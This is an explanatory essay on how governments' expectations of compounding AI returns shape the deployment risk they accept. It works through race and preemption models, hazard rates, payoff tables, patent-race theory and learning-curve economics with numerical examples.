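# How expected compounding returns from AI affect the deployment risk that governments accept

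## What governments trade, and the terms needed to discuss it

Governments decide, directly or through the companies they regulate, how soon powerful AI systems go into use. Starting early brings economic and military gains sooner, but it also brings deployment risk, the chance that putting a system into use causes serious harm that more testing or delay would have made less likely. The harm might be an accident in a power grid or a weapons system or, in the worst case discussed in much of the literature, a loss of human control over the AI. Economists and political scientists study this trade-off between speed and safety with models of races between AI developers and between states. These models build on older ones of firms competing for patents.

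Compounding returns from AI are gains that raise the rate or size of later gains, so an early start is worth more than the time it saves. A government that expects them may fear a year's delay more than a dangerous system. Some officials already talk this way. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ranks the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals differ from the ones people intended.

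### Deploying now or in a year

Suppose two states each have a powerful AI system that works. Each can deploy it today or test it for a year first. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of technology races between great powers, models this kind of choice, in which states may use a technology before they learn how to reduce its risks.

A state deciding whether to test before deploying has to compare the harm that testing would prevent with the benefits it would lose by waiting. Suppose that deploying today carries a 10 percent chance of a serious failure, and that a year of testing would lower it to 4 percent. If a failure would do 500 units of harm, testing reduces the expected harm by 30 units (six percentage points of 500). Waiting a year would forfeit benefits worth 10 of the same units.

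With no rival in view, the state waits. If it expects a rival to deploy during that year, it also stands to lose the prize by waiting, which is the extra value that goes to whoever is first. If a year's lead is a temporary advantage worth 5, the state loses 15 in total by waiting, and it still tests. If the state thinks the lead will grow into something worth 60, it loses 70 by waiting, so it deploys today, even though the system is just as dangerous as in the first case.

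The rival can make the same calculation. A state that would have waited if its rival had also waited may therefore deploy early only because it expects the rival to. Economists call this preemption, which means acting earlier than one otherwise would so that a rival does not act first. The term does not refer to a military strike here. The side that is ahead, or deploys first, is the leader, and the other side is the follower. Older models of patent races study preemption between firms but do not include a disaster that harms both sides, so a general rule for how much risk a state accepts has to add that danger to them.

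### Three things called compounding

The 60 in the example needs a reason behind it, and the word "compounding" covers three different ones.

"Compounding returns" sometimes means only that the value of AI grows over time for everyone who has it, as savings grow at interest. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains that an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times its size as long as both grow at the same exponential rate. If gains grow by 10 percent a year, a state that starts a year late will always have about 9 percent less than it would have had. It loses that 9 percent whether its rival starts early, late or never, and the proportional gap between them does not grow, so this kind of compounding gives a state a reason to start early but no reason to get ahead of its rival.

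A lead may also widen by itself. Forethought derives this from a feedback loop in which AI can do human work, so a country can spend its output on more AI labour, which produces more output. Larger economies therefore grow faster. Output after $t$ years is $Y_0/(1-kY_0t)$, where $Y_0$ is the starting output and $k$ sets the strength of the loop. If $k$ is 0.05, two economies that start at 2 and 1 grow to 4 and 1.33 after five years, a ratio of three to one. After eight years they reach 10 and 1.67, a ratio of six to one. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year ten, so it can describe only a limited period, but during that period the leading state extends its lead because its economy is larger. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) raises the similar possibility that AI will split the world's economies as the Industrial Revolution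 did.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, works out when a temporary lead turns into one that feeds on itself. Copying and imitation close the gap in technology. At a closing rate of 0.14 a year, half of it is gone in about five years. Deployment pushes the other way, since wide use yields experience that improves the technology, and better technology leads to wider use. When hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, and both gaps would close if left alone, the lead widens if

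$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z,$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the effect of use on technology, $\rho$ is the strength of the effect of technology on use, and $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ are the rates at which the gaps in technology and in use shrink. With both gaps closing at 0.14 a year, the right-hand side is just under 0.02. Loop strengths of 0.15 each are then enough to make the lead grow, and strengths of 0.13 each are not. A small error in measuring either loop could thus turn a forecast of convergence into one of dominance.

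The remaining meaning of compounding returns is AI that speeds up AI research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries over an 18-month "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates the engineering of AI and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. By the end, research runs ten times as fast as at the start for the same computing power, and computing power also grows. The leader therefore needs about 15 months for the first half of the capability scale and about 3 for the second. This widens the gap in capability even if the follower's lag in months stays the same. A follower three months behind on the same path would be only halfway up the scale when the leader reached the top.

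A widening lead and AI-accelerated research can both make a state want to be ahead of its rival, because they make the future gap between the states depend on the current one. General growth lacks this dependence, so it cannot create the same incentive. But the research effect protects a lead only if the leader keeps its AI to itself. Whitfill notes in a forum post that a fast follower could use the leader's newest model to train the next one, without having paid to develop the models in between. Forethought also considers copying the most serious objection to its own argument, and concludes that a country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying.

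General growth and rivalry can also coexist. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, each of whose profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. A firm's own capability has the larger effect, so an equal advance by both raises both firms' profits, but each gains more if it advances alone.

### Hazard, discounting and equilibrium

The 10 percent in the example was a one-time risk on a single day. Many models instead spread the danger over time with a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year. The monthly hazards add up to 0.12, and the probability of disaster during the year is $1-e^{-0.12}$, or about 11 percent. This is less than 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if the disaster has not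 already happened. The gap is larger at higher rates. A hazard of 10 percent a month adds up to 1.2 over a year, but the probability of disaster is about 70 percent.

Testing and safety research lower the hazard. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by 0.36, which would cut that 11 percent to about 4 percent. Gan chose the 0.36 to fit a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so it illustrates how delay can help but doesn't measure how much.

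Discounting means counting a later benefit as worth less than the same benefit now. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a companion paper about competing laboratories, uses a rate of 0.25 percent a month, so a benefit of 100 due in a year counts as 97 today. This gives laboratories only a mild reason to hurry. If the model's three laboratories, racing at full speed, all slowed down together, the industry's cumulative hazard would fall by 0.083 for each month of delay. Discounting, even combined with each laboratory counting only its own share of the danger, would explain turning down an industry-wide reduction of no more than 0.0075 a month, so the contest for the prize has to explain the rest. Gan assumed the speed of the race and solved for how strongly the contest must reward it. The result therefore shows what it would take to make laboratories go that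 fast, but doesn't show that real ones face such a contest.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explains it with two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Sitting together at either shop is an equilibrium, because neither friend wants to leave alone.

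An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the players. In an example from Gan's two-country model, each state can pause or advance its AI programme. The table gives one state's payoff, and the rival's table is the same.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| State advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each state gets a higher payoff by advancing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would get 2.5 if they paused. These payoffs are based on a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if neither state advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Survival is worth 1 to each state. Strategic control is worth another 4, which goes entirely to a state that advances alone and is otherwise split between the two. Running an active programme reduces a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

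If the value of control falls from 4 to 1 and everything else stays the same, pausing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Pausing gives 1.15 against 0.8 for breaking away if the rival pauses, and 0.6 against 0.1 for racing if the rival races. This happens even though the chances of catastrophe are the same as before. The values of survival and control determine the outcome, and Gan says that no evidence guides the choice of those values.

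### Private and shared disaster

A disaster is private if it harms only the side that deployed the AI, and shared if it harms both sides. Faulty software that grounds one country's air force would be a private disaster, whereas an AI that escapes human control would probably also harm countries that didn't deploy it.

How much a state can protect itself by waiting depends on whether failures are private or shared. In the opening example, if failures are private, a state that tests for a year avoids its rival's 10 percent risk entirely. If they are shared, the rival's early deployment also imposes an expected loss of 50 (10 percent of 500) on the state that waited. Waiting still avoids adding a second risk, but it no longer keeps the state safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) subtracts the same expected loss from the leader's and follower's payoffs, whereas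 older models of investment races assign the loss from a failed project only to the investor. Roussel and colleagues also treat loss of control as harming both sides, and let that harm exceed the value of winning.

Many of these models describe firms. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms care only about their profits, which a disaster would end for both. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms also took society's losses into account. A government answers for more of those losses than a company does, which should make it more careful. But a government can also stand to gain military security, which encourages it to accept more risk. The models' numbers don't apply to states, but their reasoning may, as Fudenberg and Koh think it might for the United States and China.

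### Developing a system and deploying it

Development is the research and training that produce a system, and deployment is putting it into use. Models of AI risk differ on which of the two is dangerous, and therefore on which one a government should delay.

In Tan's model, the danger comes from deploying the system. The chance that the system is safe after a testing time $\tau$ is $1-e^{-\lambda\tau}$, where $\lambda$ is the rate of learning in safety research. If $\lambda$ is 1 a year, the chance is 63 percent after one year and 86 percent after two. A government can therefore finish its system and test it before deploying it. This would not help in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where the danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it. In that model, a side that stops development adds no further risk and keeps the income from what it has already built.

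In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same two economists assume the danger lasts as long as the best system's capability exceeds a safety threshold that rises at a steady pace. If capability is one unit above the threshold and the threshold rises half a unit a year, a complete pause still leaves both sides exposed for two years. Gan counts both the danger from having a model in use, which builds up month by month, and the danger from training a stronger one, which builds up with each step in capability. In Gan's baseline, each accounts for half of the total danger.

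The boundary is also hard to draw. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes companies that use their most capable systems internally to speed up AI research, and rules vague enough that such systems could be exempted as "research". These systems are already in use, can already do harm, and produce the kind of gain most likely to compound. A government that postpones only the public release may therefore fail to postpone the risk or slow the AI race.

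### Choosing on beliefs

A government would have to estimate every number in these examples. In a separate RAND model, the decision to accelerate depends on the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks. Roussel and colleagues also hold that states act on how bad they think a loss of control would be, even if they are wrong. Suppose the state in the opening example believes a year's lead is worth 60 when it is actually worth 5. It deploys at once, giving up safety worth 30 to avoid a delay that would have lost it only 15.

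*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, a 2024 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, notes that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, which raises the risk above what it would be if both sides knew the facts. Better information can also make a race less intense, since an actor that learns it is far behind may give up. The article uses the example of the wartime race for the first nuclear bomb, in which Allied physicists feared a German bomb that Germany was far from building.

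Arbel and Tokson argue that expecting an AI race can cause one. One state invests because it expects a race, the other sees the investment as a threat and invests too, and each round seems to confirm the first state's expectation. But believing that a lead compounds does not make it compound. If followers can copy what the leader builds, they will catch up, however firmly both governments believe otherwise.

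## Patent races and preemption, 1979 to 1987

A patent gives the first firm to make an invention the sole right to exploit it, so firms working on the same invention are in a race. Between 1979 and 1987, economists worked out how such a race changes what each firm spends, when a firm gives up, and how early it adopts a new technology. Their models leave out disasters that would harm every competitor, but they explain exactly why a rival makes a firm move sooner than it would alone. Most of those reasons also apply to governments once the payoffs are changed to the ones governments face.

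### Spending to be first

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury 1979) models a race in which each firm pays a sum $x$ at the start to obtain a hazard rate $h(x)$ of completing the invention. Its rivals' hazard rates add up to $a$. The first firm to finish earns $V$ a year forever, which is worth $V/r$ on the day of success at discount rate $r$.

To win at time $t$, a firm must finish at that moment, and nobody may have finished before. The chance of this per unit of time is $he^{-(a+h)t}$. Discounting the prize back from each possible date, adding up over all dates and subtracting the payment gives the firm's expected payoff:

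$$\Pi = \frac{V}{r}\cdot\frac{h(x)}{a+h(x)+r} - x.$$

Suppose two laboratories compete for a prize worth 49 on the day of success. The discount rate is 10 percent a year, and every 4 units of spending gives a laboratory a hazard rate of success of 10 percent a year. Loury assumes that returns to spending eventually diminish, but a constant rate simplifies the arithmetic. If each laboratory spends 5, each has a hazard rate of 0.125 and a payoff of 49 × 0.125/0.35 − 5, or 12.5. This is the highest payoff each can get when both spend the same amount.

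But a laboratory that expects its rival to spend 5 does best by spending 12, which raises its payoff to 16 and lowers the rival's to 6.7. The best reply to 12 is also 12, so each laboratory ends up spending 12 and getting 9. On average, one of them succeeds after 1.7 years, compared with 4 years if each had spent 5.

Each laboratory overspends because part of its gain comes from reducing the other's chance of winning. A laboratory that raises its spending from 5 to 12 gains 3.5 and ignores the 5.8 its rival loses. "Jointly best" here means best for the two competitors. The public may gain from an earlier discovery and prefer the faster race, so the result does not by itself show that racing is bad. If haste also brings danger, the public has a reason to want the slower pace too.

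A third laboratory would cut each one's spending from 12 to about 10, yet the first success would come sooner, after 1.3 years. Loury proves both effects in general for races that already have at least two firms. The fall in spending depends on the firm paying everything in advance. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, have the firm pay $x$ per unit of time until somebody wins, plus a fixed sum $K$ at the start. With $V$ now standing for the value of the whole prize, the payoff is

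$$\frac{Vh(x)-x}{a+h(x)+r} - K,$$

and each firm's effort rises with the number of rivals. The reason is that a firm weighs winning now against still being in the race. More rivals make it less valuable to be still in the race, so the firm pays more to end it. A government's AI programme has costs of both kinds, since data centres are largely an advance payment and salaries and electricity are running costs. Whether a third contender would make two racing states spend more or less is therefore unclear. Overspending relative to the joint optimum survives in both versions.

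Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) conclude in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* that research in a competitive market may be too fast and take too little risk. By risk they mean choosing research projects with uncertain results. Today's worries about AI concern deployment risk, and a firm can take far too much of that if its finished product can do harm, even while it takes too little risk in research.

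### Why a small lead can end a race

In Loury's model, past research never puts a laboratory ahead. A laboratory with a hazard of 0.3 per year expects to need 3.3 years when it starts, and if it has found nothing after five years, it still expects to need 3.3 more. Doraszelski (2003) calls such races "memoryless" because the knowledge a firm has built up doesn't affect what it does next. A theory of compounding returns needs the opposite assumption, that past work makes the next success more likely.

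In the simplest model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), a firm's chance of making the discovery at any given moment rises with the time it has already spent on research. Every firm works at the same fixed pace and can see how long the other has been at it. One firm alone would expect a profit, but if two firms both continued until the discovery, each would expect a loss. Under these conditions, if one firm starts even slightly earlier, the other never enters.

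The argument starts at a later date and works backwards. Research loses money at first, when success is unlikely, and becomes worthwhile with experience. If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to expect a profit from continuing even against a rival that never quits. From then on, the leader would stay in whatever the follower did, and the follower, with slightly less experience, would still expect a loss and would quit. The follower can foresee this, so it saves its money by not starting. It stays out even though its chance of winning would be almost as good as the leader's, because it could never become the favourite.

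The result depends on excluding empty threats. If the follower could commit to continuing at any cost, the leader would leave the race instead.

A small lead also fails to deter the follower when the prize is large enough for both sides to continue at an expected profit. Suppose that finishing a programme costs 20 and the follower has a 40 percent chance of winning. If the prize is 40, its expected winnings are 16 and it should quit. If the prize is 100, they are 40 and it should continue whatever the leader does. A government that expects enormous compounding gains is probably in the second position. The same applies if defeat would endanger its security, because the harm it avoids by winning adds to the prize. Falling behind can make a firm quit before either side has spent much, but it is less likely to make a state quit if that state believes the stakes are very high.

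### Leapfrogging

Followers also stay in the race if they can leapfrog, meaning overtake the leader in progress rather than win by luck at the end. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways to leapfrog.

Research may come in stages, with firms having to make a preliminary invention before they can work on the final one. A follower who makes it first jumps ahead, and the former leader may then quit. Suppose the final prize is 100, the last stage costs 10 a year, each firm's hazard rate of success in that stage is 0.4 a year, and the discount rate is 10 percent. Being alone in the last stage is then worth 60, and sharing it with a rival is worth 33 to each firm. If a rival is already there, a firm in the earlier stage that also spends 10 a year should continue only if its hazard rate for the preliminary invention times 33 exceeds 10, so it quits at a rate of 0.25 and stays at 0.35. AI development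 arguably resembles a race in stages, since a new training method can change the order of the competitors. If so, a modest lead would discourage fewer rivals than the simplest model implies.

Secrecy is the other way a follower can stay in the race. In this model, the firms need a fixed number of steps to finish, and in each period a firm can take one step, or two at more than twice the cost. Each sees the other's moves one period late, a delay called the detection lag. A follower two or more steps behind gives up. A follower one step behind sometimes takes two steps, hoping to draw level before the leader notices, and the leader sometimes does the same to prevent this. Firms that are level both take two steps per period, unless the finish is still far off. Halving the lag halves the lead at which a follower still competes, and as the lag shrinks towards zero, the smallest lead is again enough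 to make the follower give up.

A larger prize intensifies a close race but does not change a lopsided one. Suppose the leader is two steps from the finish, the follower is three steps from it, and a sprint costs 10. The follower gains from sprinting only if the leader goes slowly. The two then draw level one step from the end, where each side's position is worth half the prize minus the cost of one more sprint, or 45 if the prize is 110. In equilibrium, the leader goes slowly just often enough to make the follower indifferent between sprinting and quitting, which is 10/45 of the time, or 22 percent. With a prize of 210, this falls to 11 percent. When the gap is two steps or more, the follower quits at either prize. In this model, raising a government's estimate of the prize matters most when the two sides are nearly level and cannot see each other's latest work.

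### When rivals try hardest

In other models of the period, where research is uncertain and firms adjust their effort as they go, competition is also most intense when the race is close. Fudenberg and Koh place a 1985 model by Harris and Vickers among the early studies of preemption and of laggards who become discouraged. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and both increase their effort as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same pattern in a two-stage race, where the leader invests more and both firms step up their research if the follower catches up.

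Laboratory experiments support part of this. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had pairs of anonymous participants run ten races per session, choosing no, low or high effort in each round. They extended the 1983 model of steps by letting knowledge spill over to rivals. If both players invested in a round, each received an extra point of knowledge. Effort was highest when the players were level, lower for leaders and lowest for followers. Players also invested more after a round in which they received the extra point.

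The theory was less accurate about wasted effort. It predicts none in races with unequal starts, but players wasted effort there too, though less than in level races. Kassab and Xie also report that Zizzo's 2002 test of the Harris and Vickers model found that leaders did not invest more than followers and that effort did not respond to the gap as predicted. The evidence that level rivals try hard is stronger than the evidence for any exact relation between the gap and effort. Kassab and Xie's players also knew exactly how far ahead or behind they were, which governments usually don't.

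### Choosing a date

In the races discussed so far, nobody has the technology yet. A government that already has a working AI system faces a problem closer to that of a firm deciding when to adopt a machine that anyone can buy. In Reinganum's (1981) *On the diffusion of new technology*, a firm that waits gives up profits, especially if its rival adopts first, but the cost of adoption falls with time.

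Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, study firms that can watch each other and react. For every date, they compare $L$, the value of adopting first at that date, with $F$, the value of being second if the rival adopts first at that date.

An invented example illustrates the two values. A technology will be useful until year 20, and there is no discounting. Adopting it in year $t$ costs $(20-t)^2/2$, so the cost falls from 200 in year 0 to zero in year 20. A side gains 10 a year while it alone has the technology, and each side gains 4 a year once both have it.

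The follower's decision comes first, since the leader has to predict it. By waiting one more year the follower forgoes 4, and its adoption cost falls by about $20-t$. These are equal in year 16, so it adopts then, at a cost of 8. It gains 4 a year for four years, and $F$ is 16 − 8, or 8. The leader therefore has the technology to itself until year 16. Its value from adopting in year $t$ is

$$L(t) = 10(16-t) + 16 - \frac{(20-t)^2}{2}.$$

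| Year of first adoption | Cost to leader | $L$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | −24 | 8 |
| 2 | 162 | −6 | 8 |
| 4 | 128 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 98 | 18 | 8 |
| 8 | 72 | 24 | 8 |
| 10 | 50 | 26 | 8 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A side certain to be first would choose year 10 and get 26. But if one side plans to adopt in year 10, the other can adopt just before and get almost 26 instead of 8. The first side, expecting this, moves a little earlier still. The same reasoning applies in years 8 and 6 and stops only in year 4, when going first is worth no more than going second. Before year 4, $L$ is below $F$ and each side would rather let the other go first. Because each side fears being second, adoption happens six years earlier and the leader gets 8 units instead of 26.

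The rush comes from each side's ability to react to the other. In Reinganum's model, both sides fix their dates at the outset and cannot change them, so one could adopt in year 10 and the other in year 16. The later side would gain nothing by moving up to year 9, because the other would still adopt in year 10, and the side that moved up would get only one year alone in return for a large adoption cost. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, moving first is profitable because the rival sees it and delays its own adoption to year 16.

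Fudenberg and Tirole show that both sides can avoid preemption and adopt late together if the gain from going first is small enough. This happens in the example if the leader instead gains only 7 a year while alone and the side left behind loses 2 a year. The side left behind then has more reason to respond, and it adopts in year 14. If both wait until year 16, each gets 8. A side that adopts early enough to gain a lead gets at most 6.5, by adopting in year 13, because its rival follows a year later. If a side adopts between years 14 and 16, its rival follows at once, and each gets less than 8 (7.5 in year 15, for example). So each can safely wait as long as it trusts the other to wait.

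With the same payoffs, mutual suspicion can also sustain an early race. If each side expects the other to go first, the race moves back to year 8, when going first and going second are each worth −6. Two governments with the same technology and costs could therefore each end up 14 units better or worse off, depending on what they expect of one another.

The exact rule that $L$ equals $F$ is a result for two players. Fudenberg and Tirole find that it does not in general extend to larger groups. It therefore fits a contest between the United States and China better than one among several AI powers.

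### Adding the risk of failure

Fudenberg and Tirole's firms know that the technology will work. Their comparison of $L$ and $F$ nevertheless gives a simple rule for accepted risk, the highest risk at which a state still prefers deploying now to waiting. Let $L$ be the value of deploying first if the system works, and let $p$ be the chance that it fails. Assume that a failure costs the deployer everything, leaving it with zero, and that the follower's value $F$ is the same whether or not the leader fails. Deploying first is then worth $(1-p)L$. A state that expects its rival to deploy if it waits compares this with $F$, and it deploys as long as

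$$p < 1 - \frac{F}{L}.$$

If the leader's payoff $L$ is 10 and the follower's payoff $F$ is 4, the accepted risk is 60 percent, because at that risk deploying first has an expected value of 4, the same as coming second. If $F$ is 7, the accepted risk falls to 30 percent. The follower's payoff matters as much as the leader's, so a policy that improves it reduces the pressure to deploy even if the leader's payoff stays the same. Anything that raises $L$ relative to $F$, such as a lead that compounds, increases that pressure.

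The rule also determines how long testing lasts. Under Tan's testing formula, with safety research again at a rate of 1 a year, the chance that the system is unsafe falls to 60 percent after about six months and to 30 percent after about fourteen. Raising the value of second place from 4 to 7 would therefore lead two identical states to test for about eight months longer.

If the states accept different levels of risk, the more cautious one's limit determines when the bolder one deploys. Suppose one state would deploy at a risk of 60 percent and the other only at 30 percent. Since its rival won't deploy yet at 60 percent, the bolder state can keep testing until the risk is close to 30 percent and then deploy just before the other. This assumes that the bolder state knows its rival's limit. If it wrongly believes its rival is equally bold, it deploys at 60 percent.

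The 60 percent figure is too high for many real cases because it omits some consequences of failure. A state whose deployment fails can lose much more than the prize it hoped for. If failure leaves it at −10 instead of zero, the accepted risk becomes $(10-4)/(10+10)$, or 30 percent. A leader's failure may also clear the way for the follower. If the follower then collects the full 10, waiting becomes more attractive and the accepted risk falls from 60 to 37.5 percent. A disaster that strikes both sides has the opposite effect, because it also lowers the value of waiting, and it needs a different rule.

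The illustration also treats deployment as a single irreversible act and assumes that a government knows $p$, $L$ and $F$. In practice, a government could deploy the system in one sector, watch what happens and withdraw it. Its estimate of $L$ may also leave out much of what its citizens stand to lose.

### When second place is better

All of this assumes that going first is worth more than going second, at least at some dates. In *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, Katz and Shapiro (1987) model an innovation that can spread through licensing or copying after one firm develops it. The other firm may then benefit from its rival's success, so the usual results about races may not hold. They find that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult.

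In the rule above, copying can push $F$ above $L$. If the first state gets 10 from a system that works, and the second can copy it cheaply, avoid the first one's mistakes and get 12, the formula gives an accepted risk of −20 percent. A negative number means the state would rather be second even if the system were perfectly safe. Preemption then gives way to a waiting game, in which each state delays, hoping the other will deploy first.

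Under licensing, unlike free copying, the follower pays the leader. A fee of 3 would change the leader's payoff from 10 to 13 and the follower's from 12 to 9, and going first would again be worth a risk of up to 31 percent. Firms can enforce such fees through patent law. States have no comparable authority over one another, so a government that expects its rival to copy an AI system should usually expect no payment. Easy copying is therefore more likely to lead to waiting between states than between firms, provided both governments believe the copying will be quick. A government that puts $F$ at 4, because it expects to stay ahead of any copy, will still deploy at a risk of up to 60 percent, even if the true value of second place is 12.

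## Learning curves and growing leads, 1981 to 2010

Models of patent races and adoption take the values of finishing first and second as given. In models of learning by doing, a gap between those values can arise because a producer's costs fall as it gains experience, so a firm that sells more today can sell more cheaply later. These models are the closest older counterpart to the idea that deploying one AI system helps a country build or use the next. Between 1981 and 2010, economists worked out how large a loss a firm will accept to get an early start, and when the resulting lead lasts.

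### A loss that buys a position

Economists measure learning by how far unit cost falls each time a producer's total past output doubles. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated an average fall of 20 percent for memory chips made between 1974 and 1992. At that rate, if the first batch costs 10, the second costs 8, the fourth 6.4 and the eighth 5.1. As much as 90 percent of a new chip's output may be faulty, and experience can bring this below 10 percent.

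Michael Spence's *The Learning Curve and Competition* (1981) treats output as partly an investment, because each batch makes later ones cheaper. If a firm that plans to make eight batches adds one today, every later batch moves a step down the learning curve, so total cost rises only by 4.9, the cost of a ninth batch. Without discounting, the firm should therefore set today's price as if a batch already cost 4.9, even if it has no competitors.

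A rival gives the firm another reason to sell cheaply. Suppose two firms compete for one buyer this year and another next year. The first sale would cost either firm 10 to supply, and the firm that makes it can supply the second for 6, while its rival's cost stays at 10. Buyers will pay up to 15 but choose the lower price. Next year the experienced firm can charge just under 10, which its rival cannot match without a loss, and earn about 4, while the rival earns nothing. Each firm would therefore lose up to 4 to win the first sale, so competition drives the first price down to 6, and the winner earns back its loss next year.

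The size of the sacrifice depends on what happens to the firm that loses the first sale.

| The losing firm | Price next year | Winner's profit next year | Price this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns nothing (cost stays at 10) | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Learns half as much (cost falls to 8) | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Learns as much (cost falls to 6) | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Leaves the market | 15 | 9 | 1 |

The last row applies if staying in business costs even a little, because the losing firm expects no profit to cover that cost. Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, add such costs to their model and derive a theory of predatory pricing, in which a firm cuts its price to drive a rival out. But pricing below cost doesn't prove predation, since both firms in the first row would sell at a loss even though neither expects the other to leave. Cabral and Riordan (1997),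 in *The Learning Curve, Predation and Antitrust*, conclude that pricing below cost is neither necessary nor sufficient for predation.

*Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2007; final version 2010) computes prices over a much longer contest. In one case, each firm starts with a cost of 10 and would normally charge 12. Winning the first sale rather than losing it is worth 6.85, or about 6.5 after discounting, so each firm cuts its price to 5.48. Part of the 6.85 comes from the firm's own learning and part from denying the experience to its rival. Besanko and colleagues point to Lockheed as a possible real case, because it sold its L-1011 airliner below average variable cost for much of the aircraft's 14 years on the market. Those prices fit the model, but Lockheed may have had other reasons for setting them.

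### When a lead grows

Cabral and Riordan model two firms that sell different products to a series of buyers whose tastes the firms can't predict, so the cheaper firm doesn't always make the sale. Cabral and Riordan prove that if firms care very little or very much about the future, the leader is more likely to make the next sale, and its chance rises further as its lead grows. They also construct cases in which neither is true, with firms that have nothing more to learn after two sales.

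Cabral and Riordan find that when a longer lead keeps raising the leader's chances, a learning curve leaves the firms worse off but benefits society. The firms lose more from early price cuts than they later gain from lower costs. Strong compounding therefore need not make competitors richer, even when it makes each of them very eager to lead.

*A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) gives a general reason for leads to grow or shrink. Among several effects, the gap between two firms tends to move in whichever direction raises their combined payoff. Suppose two level firms get 5 each, while a firm two steps ahead gets 12 and its rival gets 1. If one firm is a step ahead, it will get 12 if it makes the next advance and 5 if its rival does, so the advance is worth 7 to it. The follower will get 5 or 1, so the advance is worth only 4 to the follower. The leader's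 extra incentive of 3 equals the difference between the combined payoff of 13 at the wide gap and 10 when the firms are level.

This effect could work differently between states. If two governments divide a fixed amount of power, their combined payoff is the same however wide the gap between them, so each has an equal reason to make the next advance. If a wide gap makes war more likely, their combined payoff is highest near parity, so the follower has more reason to make it. A government that expects its lead to grow because firms' leads sometimes grow is assuming that the leader gains more from a wider gap than the follower loses.

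Athey and Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and market dominance*, look for conditions under which leaders invest more than followers. In a broad class of markets they do if

- investment by one firm makes investment less worthwhile for the others;
- a firm gains less from investing when its rivals are further ahead;
- a firm gains more from investing when it is further ahead itself;
- investment is not much more expensive for a leader than for a follower.

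These conditions often hold because a leader sells more units. Cutting unit cost by 1 is worth 60 to a firm that sells 60 units and 40 to one that sells 40. The proof is simplest for firms that consider only present profits. Among firms that also weigh future profits and keep adjusting their plans, the result can reverse, particularly if there are more than two firms.

### When a lead shrinks

A leader can invest more than its follower every year and still lose most of its lead. Suppose the leader has a stock of 100 units of know-how and the follower 50, and each loses a fifth of its stock every year. If the leader adds 12 units a year and the follower 10, the leader's stock falls towards 60 while the follower's stays at 50. Athey and Schmutzler note this danger and add that leaders may run out of things to learn. A radically new technology can also help followers, because old expertise may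 be of little use with it.

Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, add that followers can benefit from the leader's investments and wait until uncertainty about the technology is resolved. Waiting is especially useful when a technology may be dangerous, because a follower that sees the leader's system fail learns something about deployment risk without having taken that risk.

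In the model of Besanko and colleagues, forgetting can make a lead permanent, even though the leader is more likely to lose know-how because it has more. At the forgetting rate of 2.75 percent used in several of their examples, a firm's chance of losing a unit of know-how is about 3 percent if it has one unit and 43 percent if it has twenty. A lead can become permanent at intermediate rates of forgetting, but it fades if forgetting is very weak and never arises if forgetting is very strong, because learning is then hardly worth paying for.

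This is because a sale also protects a firm from losing experience and leaves its rival exposed to that loss. In one example with faster forgetting, the leader has 26 units of experience and the follower has 2. The follower has a 12 percent chance of making the next sale and a 15 percent chance of losing a unit, so on average it loses experience. The leader keeps its price low enough to hold the follower's experience down.

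Expectations can also decide whether a lead lasts. Besanko and colleagues find more than one equilibrium with the same costs and forgetting rate of 2.75 percent. In one, firms expect to coexist profitably and compete less fiercely, so the leader's typical share of sales falls from 81 percent after eight periods to 53 percent after 32 and 50 percent after 64. In another, firms expect only one of them to dominate and fight to gain and hold that position, so the leader goes on winning 55 percent of sales indefinitely, long after both firms have reached the lowest possible cost.

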